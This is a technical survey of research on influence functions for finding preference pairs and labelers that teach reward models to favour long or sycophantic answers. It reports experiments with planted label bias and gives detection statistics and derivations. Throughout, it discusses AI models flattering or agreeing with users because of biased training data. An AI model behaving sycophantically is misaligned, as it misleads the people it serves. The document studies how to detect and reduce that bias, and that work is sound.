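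Real PPO runs stop well before the optimum, limit the size of each update, and learn only from replies that the model samples. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of an effect than its size. Measuring the effect itself would require retraining the reward model and repeating the reinforcement learning.

### Attribution during reinforcement learning

*GradAlign* (2026) points out that influence methods for reward models work offline and that their value for reinforcement learning is largely unexplored. Its method selects training problems whose gradients point in the same direction as those of a small validation set.

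*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) applies the same idea to the answers a model generates during PPO. Before each update, it scores each answer by the dot product between the gradient of the answer's PPO loss and the gradient of the loss on human-preferred solutions. It discards answers with negative scores and gives more weight to those with high scores. This method usually beat ordinary PPO on mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning problems.

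Both methods score material used in reinforcement learning, not the human comparisons the reward was learned from. Tracing flattery back to a comparison would also require working out how that comparison changed the reward for each sampled answer.

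## How well do the scores find comparisons that reward length or flattery?

A detector of biased comparisons is easiest to test on data where the biased comparisons are already known. Min and colleagues created such data by swapping labels in a public dataset, then checked whether the swapped pairs had harmful influence scores. They also searched the original labels for mistakes. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of either test. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias scored preference pairs for general pruning and did not test for length or flattery bias.

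### Planting a bias in the labels

Both experiments used the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference dataset. For the length experiment, Min and colleagues drew 15,000 pairs at random and labeled the longer response as the chosen one in a fifth of them. Most of those pairs already had that label, so this changed only 984 labels, or 6.56% of the total.

For the sycophancy experiment, Min and colleagues drew 15,000 pairs from a later portion of the dataset, because flattery is more common in models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate each response's sycophancy from 1 to 5 and averaged the two ratings. If the chosen response scored lower than the rejected one by less than 1.5 points, they swapped the labels. This changed 4.17% of the labels, about 626.

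These ratings are a rough measure of flattery. On 100 responses that two researchers also rated, the language models' scores correlated at 0.56 with the researchers' combined scores. The two researchers' ratings correlated at 0.62 with each other.

Min and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-3-8B reward model on each dataset for four epochs and scored the pairs with their compressed version of DataInf. The query was the loss on held-out pairs whose preferred response lacked the bias. They used the Concise set for length (2,629 pairs in which the shorter response was preferred) and the Less Sycophantic set for sycophancy (171 pairs in which the less sycophantic response was preferred).

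### How often the scores rank planted pairs higher

A detector flags every pair whose score exceeds some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the planted pairs but also flags more of the unaltered ones. The ROC curve plots the share of planted pairs caught against the share of unaltered pairs flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the probability that a random planted pair has a higher score than a random unaltered one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

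Min and colleagues compared influence scores with four other scores. The confidence score flags pairs in which the reward model gives the chosen response a low probability of winning. The entropy score depends on how evenly the model divides probability between the two responses. The other two scores measure how far a pair's activations lie from those of the validation pairs.

| Score | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy |
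|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Confidence | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Influence scores clearly outperformed the two distance methods, even though those methods used whichever layer of the network gave them the best result.

The comparison with confidence is the most informative because ranking pairs by low confidence is the same as ranking them by $1-\sigma(m)$, the gradient factor in the influence formula. For length, that factor alone gives an AUC of 0.616, while the full formula gives 0.800. Most of the improvement over chance therefore comes from the rest of the formula, which compares the pair's gradient with the query's.

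### How many pairs a person would have to reread

Planted pairs are rare, so even with an AUC of 0.8, a modest rate of false alarms produces a long list. Min and colleagues report the true negative rate at 80% recall, which is the share of unaltered pairs that stay off the list when the threshold is low enough to catch 80% of the planted ones. For influence scores, this rate is 0.664 for length and 0.489 for sycophancy.

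In the length experiment, 80% of the 984 planted pairs is 787. The other 14,016 pairs produce $0.336 \times 14{,}016 \approx 4{,}709$ false alarms. The list therefore has 5,496 pairs, of which 14.3% are planted. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Method | Pairs to reread | Planted pairs among them | Share planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, influence | 5,496 | 787 | 14.3% |
| Length, confidence | 9,743 | 787 | 8.1% |
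| Length, random order | 12,000 | 787 | 6.6% |
| Sycophancy, influence | 7,846 | 501 | 6.4% |
| Sycophancy, confidence | 10,606 | 501 | 4.7% |
| Sycophancy, random order | 12,000 | 501 | 4.2% |

Influence scores reduce the reading needed to find altered pairs by more than half for length and by about a third for sycophancy. But six out of seven pairs on the length list, and about 15 out of 16 on the sycophancy list, are unaltered. Deleting or swapping everything on either list would change thousands of labels to correct a few hundred.

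The scores work better at the top of the list. Average precision, the share of planted pairs averaged over all levels of recall, was 0.237 for length and 0.121 for sycophancy, or 3.6 and 2.9 times what a random order would give. The scores are therefore more useful to a developer who has time to reread a few hundred pairs than to one who wants to find nearly every biased label.

### A rule that only counts tokens

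The length experiment lacks an obvious baseline, a rule that flags every pair whose chosen response is longer. Min and colleagues made every planted pair with a longer chosen response, so this rule would catch them all without a reward model.

The rule would also flag many unaltered pairs. In the validation data, the longer response won 57% of the time. If the training pairs were similar before the swaps, the rule would flag 61% of the unaltered ones. The estimate rises to 72% if it is based instead on the planting procedure, which changed only 984 of the 3,000 labels it covered. These estimates put the rule's AUC between 0.64 and 0.69, higher than that of any of the four baselines.

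Influence scores still do better, so they must contain more information than which response is longer. Even if they ranked every planted pair above every pair whose chosen response is the shorter one, reaching an AUC of 0.80 would also require them to rank a planted pair above an unaltered pair whose chosen response is the longer one at least 67% of the time.

For sycophancy, rating the responses directly looks much more effective than using influence scores. In the validation data, the chosen response had the higher sycophancy rating in 150 of 1,071 pairs. If the training data were similar, flagging all such pairs would catch the 626 planted ones along with about 2,100 others, for an AUC of 0.93. This comparison favors the ratings, because the same ratings were used to choose which labels to swap. Still, a developer who can rate every response for flattery should probably do that first.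 Influence scores are more useful for a problem that is easy to show in examples but hard to describe in a rating scale.

### The comparison with language-model judges

Min and colleagues also used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge which response in each pair was better. A judge gives one verdict per pair rather than a score, so they compared the methods at each judge's false alarm rate. Influence scores caught more of the planted pairs that reward length, by 5.3% against GPT-4o and 25.6% against Gemini. For sycophancy, the advantages were 14.8% and 11.9%.

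The prompt asked for the "most helpful and honest response" and included three worked examples, but did not mention length or flattery. Increasing the number to 50 did not help Gemini. A prompt that described the bias might have helped.

Both judges are also obsolete. In Rosser and Lee's test with risky financial advice, a newer judge, Gemini 3 Flash, identified 97.3% of the bad examples. EK-FAC influence scores identified 70.8%, and random selection would have found about half. That setting suited the judge, so the result doesn't show which method would now do better on preference pairs. But it does mean that beating judges from 2024 is weak evidence that influence scores would beat current ones.

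### What the flagged pairs look like

Min and colleagues show the four pairs with the most harmful scores in each experiment. In the length experiment, three of the four were planted, and the chosen response was the wordier one in all of them. In one pair, a user asks whether to wear a rash guard for swimming. The shorter response is yes, and the longer one covers open water, beaches and pools separately.

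In the sycophancy experiment, only one of the four was planted, but the others also look biased. In one pair, a user thanks the assistant for analyzing a story. The rejected response is "You're welcome!" The chosen response expresses sorrow about the user's "unhappy experience" and offers support with romantic relationships, apparently mistaking the story for the user's life.

That reply is also far longer than the rejected one, so the pair would train the model to prefer length as well as sympathy. Some of the success on sycophancy may therefore come from detecting length. Validation pairs with responses of equal length would help separate the two effects.

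In two of the most helpful pairs in the length experiment, the preferred response is short but doesn't answer the question. One user asks how to become a children's book author and another asks how to soothe an aching tooth, and both preferred responses only ask for more information. Every pair in the Concise set rewards brevity, so training pairs that also reward brevity score as helpful even when the short response is poor.

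### Mistakes in the original labels

Unlike planted labels, which follow a rule, real labelers' mistakes have many causes. In the review of original labels described in the opening section, Min and colleagues compared the 100 most harmful pairs for each bias with 100 random ones. Four reviewers, including two of the paper's authors, chose the more helpful and honest response or declared a tie, without seeing the original labels.

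| Sample | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random 100, length data | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Top 100 for sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random 100, sycophancy data | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The share of wrong labels in the top 100 was 34 percentage points higher for length and 22 points higher for sycophancy. At this sample size, the 95% margin of error is about 12 or 13 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap.

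Some of the mistakes are obvious. In one example, a user asks whom to call when locked out of a car. The chosen response recommends an app for getting a jump-start, which would not open the door, while the rejected one suggests the manufacturer's roadside assistance number. The sycophancy examples are more debatable. In one, a user says that "God bless" is a good sentiment, and the chosen response begins "Absolutely. I personally agree." Many people would not consider it a mistake to prefer this reply.

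The reviewers judged whether each label was wrong, but not why. A label can be wrong for reasons unrelated to length, and pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels tend to have large scores for any query. It would have helped to also review the 100 pairs with the lowest confidence and 100 random pairs in which the longer response won. Without these samples, the survey shows that influence scores find wrong labels better than chance, but not that they find length bias in particular.

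The random samples also show a weakness in the planted test. If 33% of the original sycophancy labels were wrong, some of the swaps corrected a mistake. Assuming the swapped pairs resembled the random sample, this happened to about 200 of the 626 planted sycophancy labels and 130 of the 984 planted length labels. An accurate detector of wrong labels should not flag those pairs, but leaving them unflagged lowers its AUC. This may partly explain why the result for sycophancy was lower.

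### How much depends on the validation set

Min and colleagues repeated the length experiment with the opposite query, a Verbose set of 3,492 pairs in which the longer response won. The AUC fell to 0.202, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The planted pairs looked helpful with the Verbose set about as reliably as they had looked harmful with the Concise set.

The influence formula suggests an explanation. The sign of a score depends largely on whether the chosen response is longer, and reversing the query flips that sign but leaves the gradient factor $1-\sigma(m)$ unchanged. This factor tends to be larger for planted pairs because the model more often misranks them, so their scores are larger in magnitude for both the original and the reversed query.

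If this is right, multiplying the difference in length between the two responses by $1-\sigma(m)$ should give a score that does nearly as well with much less computation, since it needs no gradients. Min and colleagues do not report such a test.

Using the full validation set, which includes both short and long winners, gave worse results than the Concise set but still detected planted pairs. Influence scores are linear in the query, so the full set's scores are a weighted average of the scores from its two halves, and the effects of length should partly cancel. The remaining signal could reflect response quality, or it could reflect unequal weights, since the loss gives more weight to validation pairs that the model gets wrong.

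The AUC, averaged over five random validation subsets of each size, stopped improving at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy. Most developers could write or check that many pairs.

The pairs have to resemble the training data, however. Min and colleagues also built a length query from HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, using 145 pairs in which the more helpful response was shorter. The AUC dropped from 0.800 to 0.620, about the same as for confidence, which needs no validation set. The number of pairs cannot explain the drop, because 50 pairs from the original dataset were enough. HelpSteer2's prompts come from real ChatGPT users and range from a single keyword to long instructions, while Anthropic's are mostly simple questions. HelpSteer2's responses were also written by a newer model.

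The change of dataset should have mattered less if the scores measured an abstract preference for brevity. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason for the drop. Kim, Jung and colleagues varied the task and the answer format of supervised fine-tuning examples independently and compared the gradients. Gradients from different benchmarks with the same answer format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 after correction for noise, while those from the same benchmark in two different formats had a similarity near zero.

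DataInf's scores are often close to plain gradient dot products, so they may have the same weakness. That would help explain why a query from a differently written dataset works poorly, and why length, a matter of form, is easier to detect than flattery, which depends on what the user said. But Kim and colleagues did not study preference pairs, where subtracting one response's gradient from the other's removes some of the effect of their shared format.

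### Correcting one bias can worsen another

When Min and colleagues swapped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and retrained, accuracy rose on the Concise and Less Sycophantic sets but fell on the opposite sets. A developer who corrects labels this way should therefore test for other biases as well as the targeted one.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows how a length penalty during reinforcement learning can do harm. The penalty shortened the responses of a three-billion-parameter Llama model as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark did not change, so that benchmark alone would not have revealed the harm.

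Lamparth and colleagues explain this as pressure moving from one feature to another. Length, confidence and flattery are correlated in preference data, so a model that can no longer earn reward from one may rely more on the others. They changed the reward rather than the labels, so the size of the effect may differ after relabeling. They recommend optimizing a chat model against the corrected reward and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in its responses, which also applies after relabeling.

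### When no small group of pairs is responsible

The planted bias is deliberately concentrated in a small share of the pairs, about one in 15 for length and one in 24 for sycophancy. Real bias may be spread over most of the dataset, or may not come from the preference pairs at all.

Even planted errors are harder to find in realistic data. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports that influence scores found over 90% of mislabeled handwritten digits with less than 1% false alarms. On chest X-rays, the scores of mislabeled and correctly labeled images overlapped much more. The paper suggests that likely causes are limited training data, model complexity and a last-layer approximation of the Hessian.

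A preference for length can also arise without any labeler preferring long answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on Anthropic's dataset with randomly swapped labels. As the share of swapped labels rose from zero to half, the correlation between response length and reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39. When half the labels are swapped, they carry no information about quality, yet the models still gave longer responses higher scores. An influence query about length would mark as harmful only the careless labels that happen to favor the longer response, even though the other careless labels have the same cause.

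Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that reward models trained on ordinary data often relied on features such as length more than human preferences would justify. In such cases, the model exaggerates a weak pattern in the data, and correcting a few extreme pairs may not remove the exaggeration.

Sycophancy may arise before preference training, and ranking preference pairs cannot find the source of sycophancy that a model already had. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

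Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, reach a different conclusion about one of the same models, Olmo 3 7B. They asked it 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. Yang and colleagues also tested the model by disputing correct answers, but with mathematical and medical questions, and found a rise only from 60.5% to 63.8%. How much sycophancy can be attributed to preference training therefore depends on how one measures it.

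Blank and colleagues then looked for the responsible pairs with the probe method from Goodfire, which had worked well for harmful compliance. Removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs barely changed the model's sycophancy. The data also contained no clear examples of sycophancy. Only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and both responses in each pair made the requested correction. According to a language-model judge, about 6% of both the chosen and the rejected responses agreed with the user's stance.

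The sycophancy came from the choice of models used to write the responses. In about half the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping all their labels brought it down to 0.6%. DPO therefore appears to have taught the trained model the general differences between the two response models, including the tendency to give in to objections, which is not visible in any single pair.

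About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect. Removing 60,000 pairs leaves 200,000, more than twice that many, so the filter could have worked only if a small group of pairs produced most of the effect. Influence scores would have the same problem. Even if every score were accurate, each would be tiny, and the top-ranked pairs would differ little from the rest.

Human labels can also contain a bias that is small in each comparison but spread across many. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives whether a reward model will favor agreement from an average over the whole population of comparisons. If labelers slightly favor agreement across many close decisions, that can therefore be enough to make the model favor it, even if a reviewer would accept every one of those decisions.

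Examining the dataset as a whole is a more promising way to find such biases than ranking its pairs. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) split a model's activations into interpretable features, then test which features differ most between chosen and rejected responses across the dataset. In Olmo 3's preference data, this analysis pointed to sycophancy and weaker safeguards before any training on the pairs. As a simpler precaution, Blank and colleagues suggest having models with similar rates of sycophancy write the chosen and rejected responses.

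## Can the influence be traced to particular labelers?

A few labelers can introduce a bias that is too faint to see in any single pair. If a dataset records who labeled each pair, a developer can combine the pairs' influence scores into a score for each labeler, then review the work of those who seem to do the most harm. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this with real labelers of preference pairs, and none appears to have tied sycophancy to named or numbered labelers. Min and colleagues detected "labeler bias" that they had created by swapping labels across a pooled dataset, regardless of who had supplied the labels.

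Pooled data doesn't show whether the influence comes from particular labelers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset and found that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's views. This pattern could come from a few labelers who strongly prefer agreement or from a slight preference that nearly everyone shares.

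### Adding up or averaging

Let $P_a$ be the set of pairs that labeler $a$ judged and $n_a$ their number. The two obvious labeler scores are the sum and the mean:

$$S_a = \sum_{k \in P_a} \mathcal{I}(k), \qquad M_a = \frac{S_a}{n_a}.$$

The sum and the mean of a labeler's influence scores can rank labelers in opposite orders. A labeler with 400 pairs averaging +0.02 has a total of 8, while one with 40 pairs averaging +0.10 has a total of 4. The sum estimates the effect of removing all of a labeler's pairs. In a dataset of 15,000 pairs, removing the first labeler's should lower the query loss by 8/15,000, twice as much as removing the second's. The mean describes a labeler's typical pair, so it is more useful for deciding who needs the instructions explained again or who should get the next batch.

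Means from few pairs are noisy. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the mean is 0.025 for 400 pairs and 0.079 for 40, so neither labeler's mean is clearly different from zero. A common remedy is to pull each mean toward the overall average, more strongly when it comes from fewer pairs. If labelers' true means vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best estimates are 0.016 for the first labeler and 0.029 for the second. The second labeler still looks worse per pair, but by much less than before.

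Labeler scores, like pair scores, are relative, because the labelers' totals add up to zero at a minimum of the training loss. Unless every total is zero, at least one labeler's total is positive, even if everyone worked carefully.

### When a labeler's pairs act together

Adding up scores assumes that the effects of the pairs add up too. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested this assumption on logistic regression models. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups of related training examples, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data, and retrained without each group. The summed influences ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but were often far from the actual effects, which were usually larger.

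One reason is that removing a group also removes its curvature. The influence formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, including the part that the group itself supplies. Consider a group of identical examples that supplies a share $s$ of the damped curvature in its direction. Koh and colleagues show that a Newton step, which uses the curvature left after removal, gives

$$\text{effect of removal on a prediction} \approx \frac{\text{summed influence}}{1-s}.$$

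Two labelers with the same sum can have very different effects. A labeler who supplies 10% of the curvature in some direction has an effect about 1.1 times the sum. The effect is five times the sum for a labeler who supplies 80%, perhaps because nobody else handles prompts that call for a refusal.

The query contributes a second error if it is a loss, because a loss curves. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* corrects for this by adding a quadratic term:

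$$\Delta Q_{\text{remove}} \approx -\frac{1}{n}S_a + \frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_a^\top H_Q\, u_a, \qquad u_a = H^{-1}\sum_{k\in P_a}\nabla\ell_k,$$

where $H_Q$ is the Hessian of the query. For similar pairs, the first term grows with their number and the second with its square. Suppose that removing one pair lowers the query loss by 0.001 to first order, and that the quadratic term for one pair is 0.000001. Removing 100 such pairs lowers the loss by 0.09 instead of the 0.10 that the sum predicts. Removing 400 lowers it by 0.24 instead of 0.40.

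If a labeler's pairs help on the query, both errors make the sum too small, because removing the pairs moves the model further than predicted and raises the loss faster. If the pairs are harmful, the two errors push the sum in opposite directions. This agrees with an exception that Koh and colleagues found, in which the sum did not consistently underestimate the effect when removing a group lowered the test loss.

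The quadratic term improved the correlation with retraining in all six small-scale tests in the interaction paper, by as much as 0.67. The examples within each group were deliberately similar, as one labeler's pairs may be if the labeler has a strong taste. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) reports that correcting for the missing curvature helped in linear models, but that in deep networks neither the plain sum nor the corrected estimate correlated significantly with retraining. Nobody seems to have tested either correction on a reward model.

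The closest real example of a labeler score comes from text inference. Crowdworkers wrote the second sentence of each pair in MultiNLI, a dataset of about 393,000 sentence pairs, to agree with the first, contradict it or do neither. Koh and colleagues added up the influence of each worker's examples on the test loss and compared the totals with the results of retraining. The rank correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of the text. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict the worker's influence, and workers who improved performance on some genres lowered it on others.

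This is encouraging for labeler scores, but the model was a logistic regression on averaged word vectors that classified only 50.4% of test examples correctly. The workers also wrote text rather than choosing between two responses, so their influence included the effect of their writing style. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) proposes using influence functions to estimate how individual experts affect a model's predictions, also outside preference learning.

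### Different prompts and harder pairs

Even an accurate labeler score mixes a person's judgment with the work that person happened to receive. The pairwise formula makes it possible to separate the two. Call the responses 1 and 2, let $p$ be the reward model's probability that response 1 wins, and let $z$ be 1 if the labeler chose response 1 and 0 otherwise. The score of the pair is then

$$\mathcal{I}(k) = (z-p)\,D, \qquad D = \nabla Q^\top H^{-1}\big(\nabla r_1 - \nabla r_2\big).$$

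$D$ depends on the prompt and the responses but not on the label. It measures how much training the model toward response 1 raises the query loss. The labeler contributes only $z$, so a labeler's score is a sum of the differences between their labels and the model's predictions, each weighted by the pair's $D$.

If a labeler's choices follow the model's probabilities, the expected score is zero whichever prompts the labeler gets. Prompts with a large $D$ only make the score noisier. But if the model's probabilities are wrong for some kinds of prompts, as they often are for hard ones, the expected score can depend on which prompts the labeler gets.

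Equally accurate labelers can get very different scores if one is given harder pairs. Suppose two labelers both pick the correct response 90% of the time, but the model gives that response a probability of 88% on the first labeler's pairs and 50% on the second's. The query penalizes length, and correct responses tend to be longer, so let $D$ be 0.25 for the correct response in every pair. The mean scores are $(0.90 - 0.88) \times 0.25 = 0.005$ for the first labeler and $(0.90 - 0.50) \times 0.25 = 0.10$ for the second, so the second looks 20 times as harmful.

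The model has also trained on these labels, so a labeler who supplied a large part of the dataset has pulled $p$ toward their own choices. This shrinks $z-p$ for that labeler and enlarges it for anyone who disagrees with them. Scoring each labeler's pairs with a model trained only on the other labelers' pairs would avoid this, but it requires at least a few extra training runs.

The cleanest solution is to compare labelers on the same pairs. If one labeler picks response 1 and another picks response 2, their scores differ by exactly $D$, no matter how hard the pair is for the model. This requires a dataset in which several people judged the same pairs.

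### Datasets that identify labelers

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset called Community Alignment and compares it with two older ones. One of these, PRISM, contains conversations between people in many countries and 21 language models.

| | Anthropic helpful-harmless | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
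| Labelers | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Separates data by labeler | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per labeler | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Labelers per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Anthropic's dataset has an average of 1,473 comparisons per labeler, which would be plenty for a labeler score, but it does not identify who made each comparison. PRISM does, but a typical participant made only 19. With the standard deviation of 0.5 assumed earlier, the standard error of a labeler's mean would be 0.11 for a typical PRISM participant and 0.06 for a typical Community Alignment labeler. Community Alignment is the best candidate of the three, since its shared prompts also allow labelers to be compared on the same pairs. However, its labelers chose among four responses at a time, so each choice yields three pairs with the same winner, which are not independent evidence about the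 labeler.

Two other datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, have several people's judgments of each pair. HelpSteer2 at first contained only average scores, and its developers later added the individual annotations, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). Individual annotations show when people disagreed about a pair, but scoring a labeler also requires an identifier that links that person's judgments across pairs. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that such identifiers "may be available, but not reliably".

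*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a study of PRISM, shows how hard it is to measure one person's taste from a few conversations. It estimated how strongly each of 1,396 participants rewarded length and 11 other features of a response. Participants differed in stable ways, most of all on length. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across participants. Adjusting for differences in their prompts barely changed this spread.

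The estimates for individuals were nearly useless, though. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu randomly split each participant's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately for each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulations in which participants really did differ by the estimated amount produced correlations about as low, so the problem was the small number of conversations per participant (a median of six). Influence scores would suffer from the same shortage of data and add approximation error. Before acting on labeler scores, a developer should split each labeler's pairs in the same way and check that the two halves agree.

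### The Alice and Bob simulation

Min and colleagues ran one experiment on labelers themselves, but both labelers were simulated. Alice is an expert with time to label only a few pairs. Bob is a non-expert who labels many and wants to learn to judge as Alice does.

The responses came from HelpSteer2, in which people rated each response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A simulated labeler multiplies each rating by its own weight, adds up the results, and prefers the response with the higher total. Alice's weights were 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, which HelpSteer2's developers had used for the RewardBench benchmark. Min and colleagues tried five sets of weights for Bob.

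The weights can make Alice and Bob disagree when two responses are equally correct and coherent, but one scores 1 point higher on complexity and 2 points higher on verbosity. Alice gives that response $0.47 - 0.66 = -0.19$ relative to the other and rejects it. If Bob had the same weights as Alice except for +0.33 on verbosity, he would give it $0.47 + 0.66 = 1.13$ and choose it. If the wordier response were also 1 point more correct, both would choose it, and their choices would give no information about how they differ.

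The experiment had four steps:

1. Bob labels 8,218 pairs, and a reward model trains on his labels.
2. Alice labels 432 other pairs, which serve as the query.
3. Influence scores divide Bob's pairs into those that raise the loss on Alice's pairs and those that lower it.
4. A support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the boundary that best separates two classes, separates the harmful pairs from the helpful ones by their quality ratings. The result determines Bob's new weights.

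Bob's agreement with Alice on the training pairs rose by 15.8%, and the reward model's accuracy on Alice's pairs rose by 2.2%. The cosine similarity between Bob's and Alice's weights rose by 0.45. A cosine of 1 would mean that Bob weighs the four qualities in the same proportions as Alice and so always makes the same choice. When Min and colleagues replaced the influence scores with either of two distance measures, all three results got worse. About 50 of Alice's pairs were enough for an accurate update.

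The small gain in reward-model accuracy suggests that correcting a labeler's weights may matter less to the finished model than the 15.8% implies. A reward model trained on Bob's original labels may already have ranked most of Alice's pairs correctly, since the two labelers agree whenever one response is much better.

Min and colleagues point out that Alice and Bob share the same underlying quality ratings and differ only in how they weigh them, while a real non-expert might also misjudge correctness. New weights would not help someone who mistakes a confidently stated error for a fact. Min and colleagues also note that real labelers are unlikely to revise their approach by studying thousands of influence scores, and would more plausibly look at a few extreme pairs. They call for experiments with several labelers, with real people, and with strategies that are not simple weighted sums.

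The simulation also does not test whether the responsible labeler can be found, because Bob labeled every training pair. It lacks a simple comparison in which Bob rates Alice's 432 pairs on the four qualities and looks for weights that reproduce her choices. Min and colleagues rule this out by assuming that Bob cannot see the quality ratings for Alice's pairs, but a real labeler could read the responses and rate them.

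Real experts and non-experts can also disagree in ways that the simulation's binary labels cannot represent. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained internal annotators and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs, with ties allowed. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, so in most of their disagreements, one group saw a difference where the other saw a tie.

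### Error or a difference in values

A harmful score means that a labeler's choices make the model fit the query less well. If the query consists of Alice's pairs, the score measures disagreement with Alice, who may just have different tastes.

Annotators often disagree about which response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found such disagreement in about 39% of MultiPref's pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that disagreement can come from an ambiguous request or differing values, as well as from mistakes.

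In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used Community Alignment's labeler identifiers to find which preferences vary most from person to person. They fitted a model that predicts choices from features of the responses and lets the weight on a feature differ between labelers. The most divisive feature was whether a response used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most labelers preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. If the query consisted of pairs in which the list won, the labels from people who preferred paragraphs would tend to be scored as harmful, and deleting them would remove a legitimate preference from the data.

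The same applies to length. If the weights that Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated follow a bell curve, about 9% of PRISM's participants rewarded shorter answers, while most rewarded longer ones. This does not look like carelessness, because participants who asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings.

More accurate labelers do not necessarily have more influence, even when there are right answers. Koh and colleagues also studied a medical dataset in which short rules, rather than people, labeled the examples. Rules that covered more examples had more influence on test performance, but more precise rules did not.

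A developer can tell some errors from differences in values by asking labelers to judge a few of their old pairs again. A careless labeler will often reverse the earlier choice, while someone with an unusual but settled taste will mostly repeat it. Written reasons also help, and the Community Alignment dataset has them for 44% of its comparisons. The developer can also compute the labeler scores for several queries, each built from the choices of experts with different tastes. Random mistakes should look harmful on most of the queries, whereas a preference for paragraphs will look harmful on some and helpful on others.

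None of these checks would reveal a problem that all the labelers share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many people's choices in the same direction, perhaps toward warmer and more validating responses. They offer no direct evidence for this hypothesis in preference data. If it is true, comparing labelers with each other would miss the shift, because the model would have learned it as the norm. Comparing each labeler's choices at different times, or under different working conditions, would be more likely to reveal it.

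## How accurate are these estimates?

The classical formula gives the exact rate at which the query changes if training has reached a minimum and the loss curves upward in every direction there. Using that rate to predict the effect of deleting data also requires the deletion to be small.

Preference training rarely meets the first two conditions. Min and colleagues trained their reward models for four epochs (passes over the data), and Zhang and colleagues used two in their main DPO experiments. Developers often stop training early on purpose, and the loss is not convex in the network's weights. As for the third condition, deleting one pair is a small change, but Fein and Aranguiz-Dias deleted up to 30% of a dataset at once.

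### Five gaps between a score and a retrained model

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between an influence estimate and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

1. **Warm-start gap.** The formula describes a small move away from the trained weights, whereas retraining starts again from the initial weights and may end at a different minimum.
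2. **Proximity gap.** Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained weights, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
3. **Non-convergence gap.** If training stopped early, further training would change the model even with no example removed.
4. **Linearization error.** The formula follows a straight line where the true response curves.
5. **Solver error.** Practical methods only approximate the inverse of the curvature matrix.

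"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" divides the difference between influence estimates and the results of leave-one-out retraining into five parts: the warm-start gap, the proximity gap, the non-convergence gap, linearization error and solver error. The paper measures each part on several kinds of model by removing 20 random examples, one at a time. All five were small for logistic regression, but in the neural networks the three gaps were much larger than the two errors. For a small language model trained for ten epochs, the largest part was the non-convergence gap, which arises when training stops before the model converges. Of the cases tested, this is probably the closest to a preference model whose training stops early.

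### The question that the formula does answer

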